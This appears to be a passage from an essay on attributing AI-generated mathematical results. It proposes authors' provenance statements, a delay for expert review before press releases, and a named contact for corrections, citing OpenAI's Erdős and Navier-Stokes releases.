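For the invented hospital paper on "admission scrambling," which reuses Okafor's trick for factory jobs, a good statement might read:

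"The model proposed scrambling the admissions before it ran any search. We then searched for the method in computer science, logistics and statistics, and found it in Okafor's 2014 paper on factory jobs, which we cite. We found no earlier source for the proof of Lemma 3."

Readers learn from the statement that the idea isn't new and where they can continue looking. Authors have to spend a few hours searching and may lose some prestige, because they have to admit how little of the work was theirs. For a company with hundreds of papers, the searches would take much longer, though a model could do the first round. The statement is only as reliable as the people who write it, unless they also keep the logs.

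### A waiting period for expert comment

OpenAI tried something similar with its Erdős result in May. According to noze, it sent the proof privately to outside mathematicians before the announcement, and nine of them wrote a 19-page companion paper. Specialists who see a proof early can point out earlier work that it fails to cite before the public reads that a machine had the idea.

Keeping a result secret for a month could also waste up to 20 months of combined work if 20 people elsewhere are working on the same problem. This is one reason to follow AGMAI's advice that labs release significant results as soon as possible. The company also risks losing priority while it waits, and the experts may not be paid for their time. With hundreds of results, there may not be enough experts.

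The company would do better to post the paper at once and delay the press release for a few weeks while specialists comment. Researchers would learn immediately that the problem is solved, and the posting date would protect the company's priority. The delay would mostly inconvenience the company's publicity department. The Clay Mathematics Institute does something comparable with its Millennium Prizes. Voss (2026) notes in *AI Ethics Row Over OpenAI's Navier-Stokes Proof* that a solution must withstand at least two years of scrutiny, which delays the prize money but not the publication of the proof.

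### A contact for corrections

Naming a contact is the easiest of these proposals to carry out. Miller was still waiting for a reply from OpenAI more than two weeks after the August release. A company could name a person for each group of papers, promise an answer within a week or two, and publish both the complaint and its decision. AGMAI's proposed repository would help by allowing comments and recording every change under a permanent identifier. Authors who cite a machine-made paper can give the version, as *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* does for the spanning-tree paper, so that readers can tell whether a correction came later.

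The company would pay for the staff, and someone would have to settle disputes about whether a step was already standard. An outside mathematician would be a more credible judge than an employee. The uncredited person would still have to read the paper and recognize their idea in it, which could take days. Companies could take on some of this work by funding specialists to look for uncredited predecessors. AGMAI wants existing nonprofit institutions to distribute the money that labs provide for understanding their results. Funding the specialists the same way would prevent a company from choosing who checks its citations.
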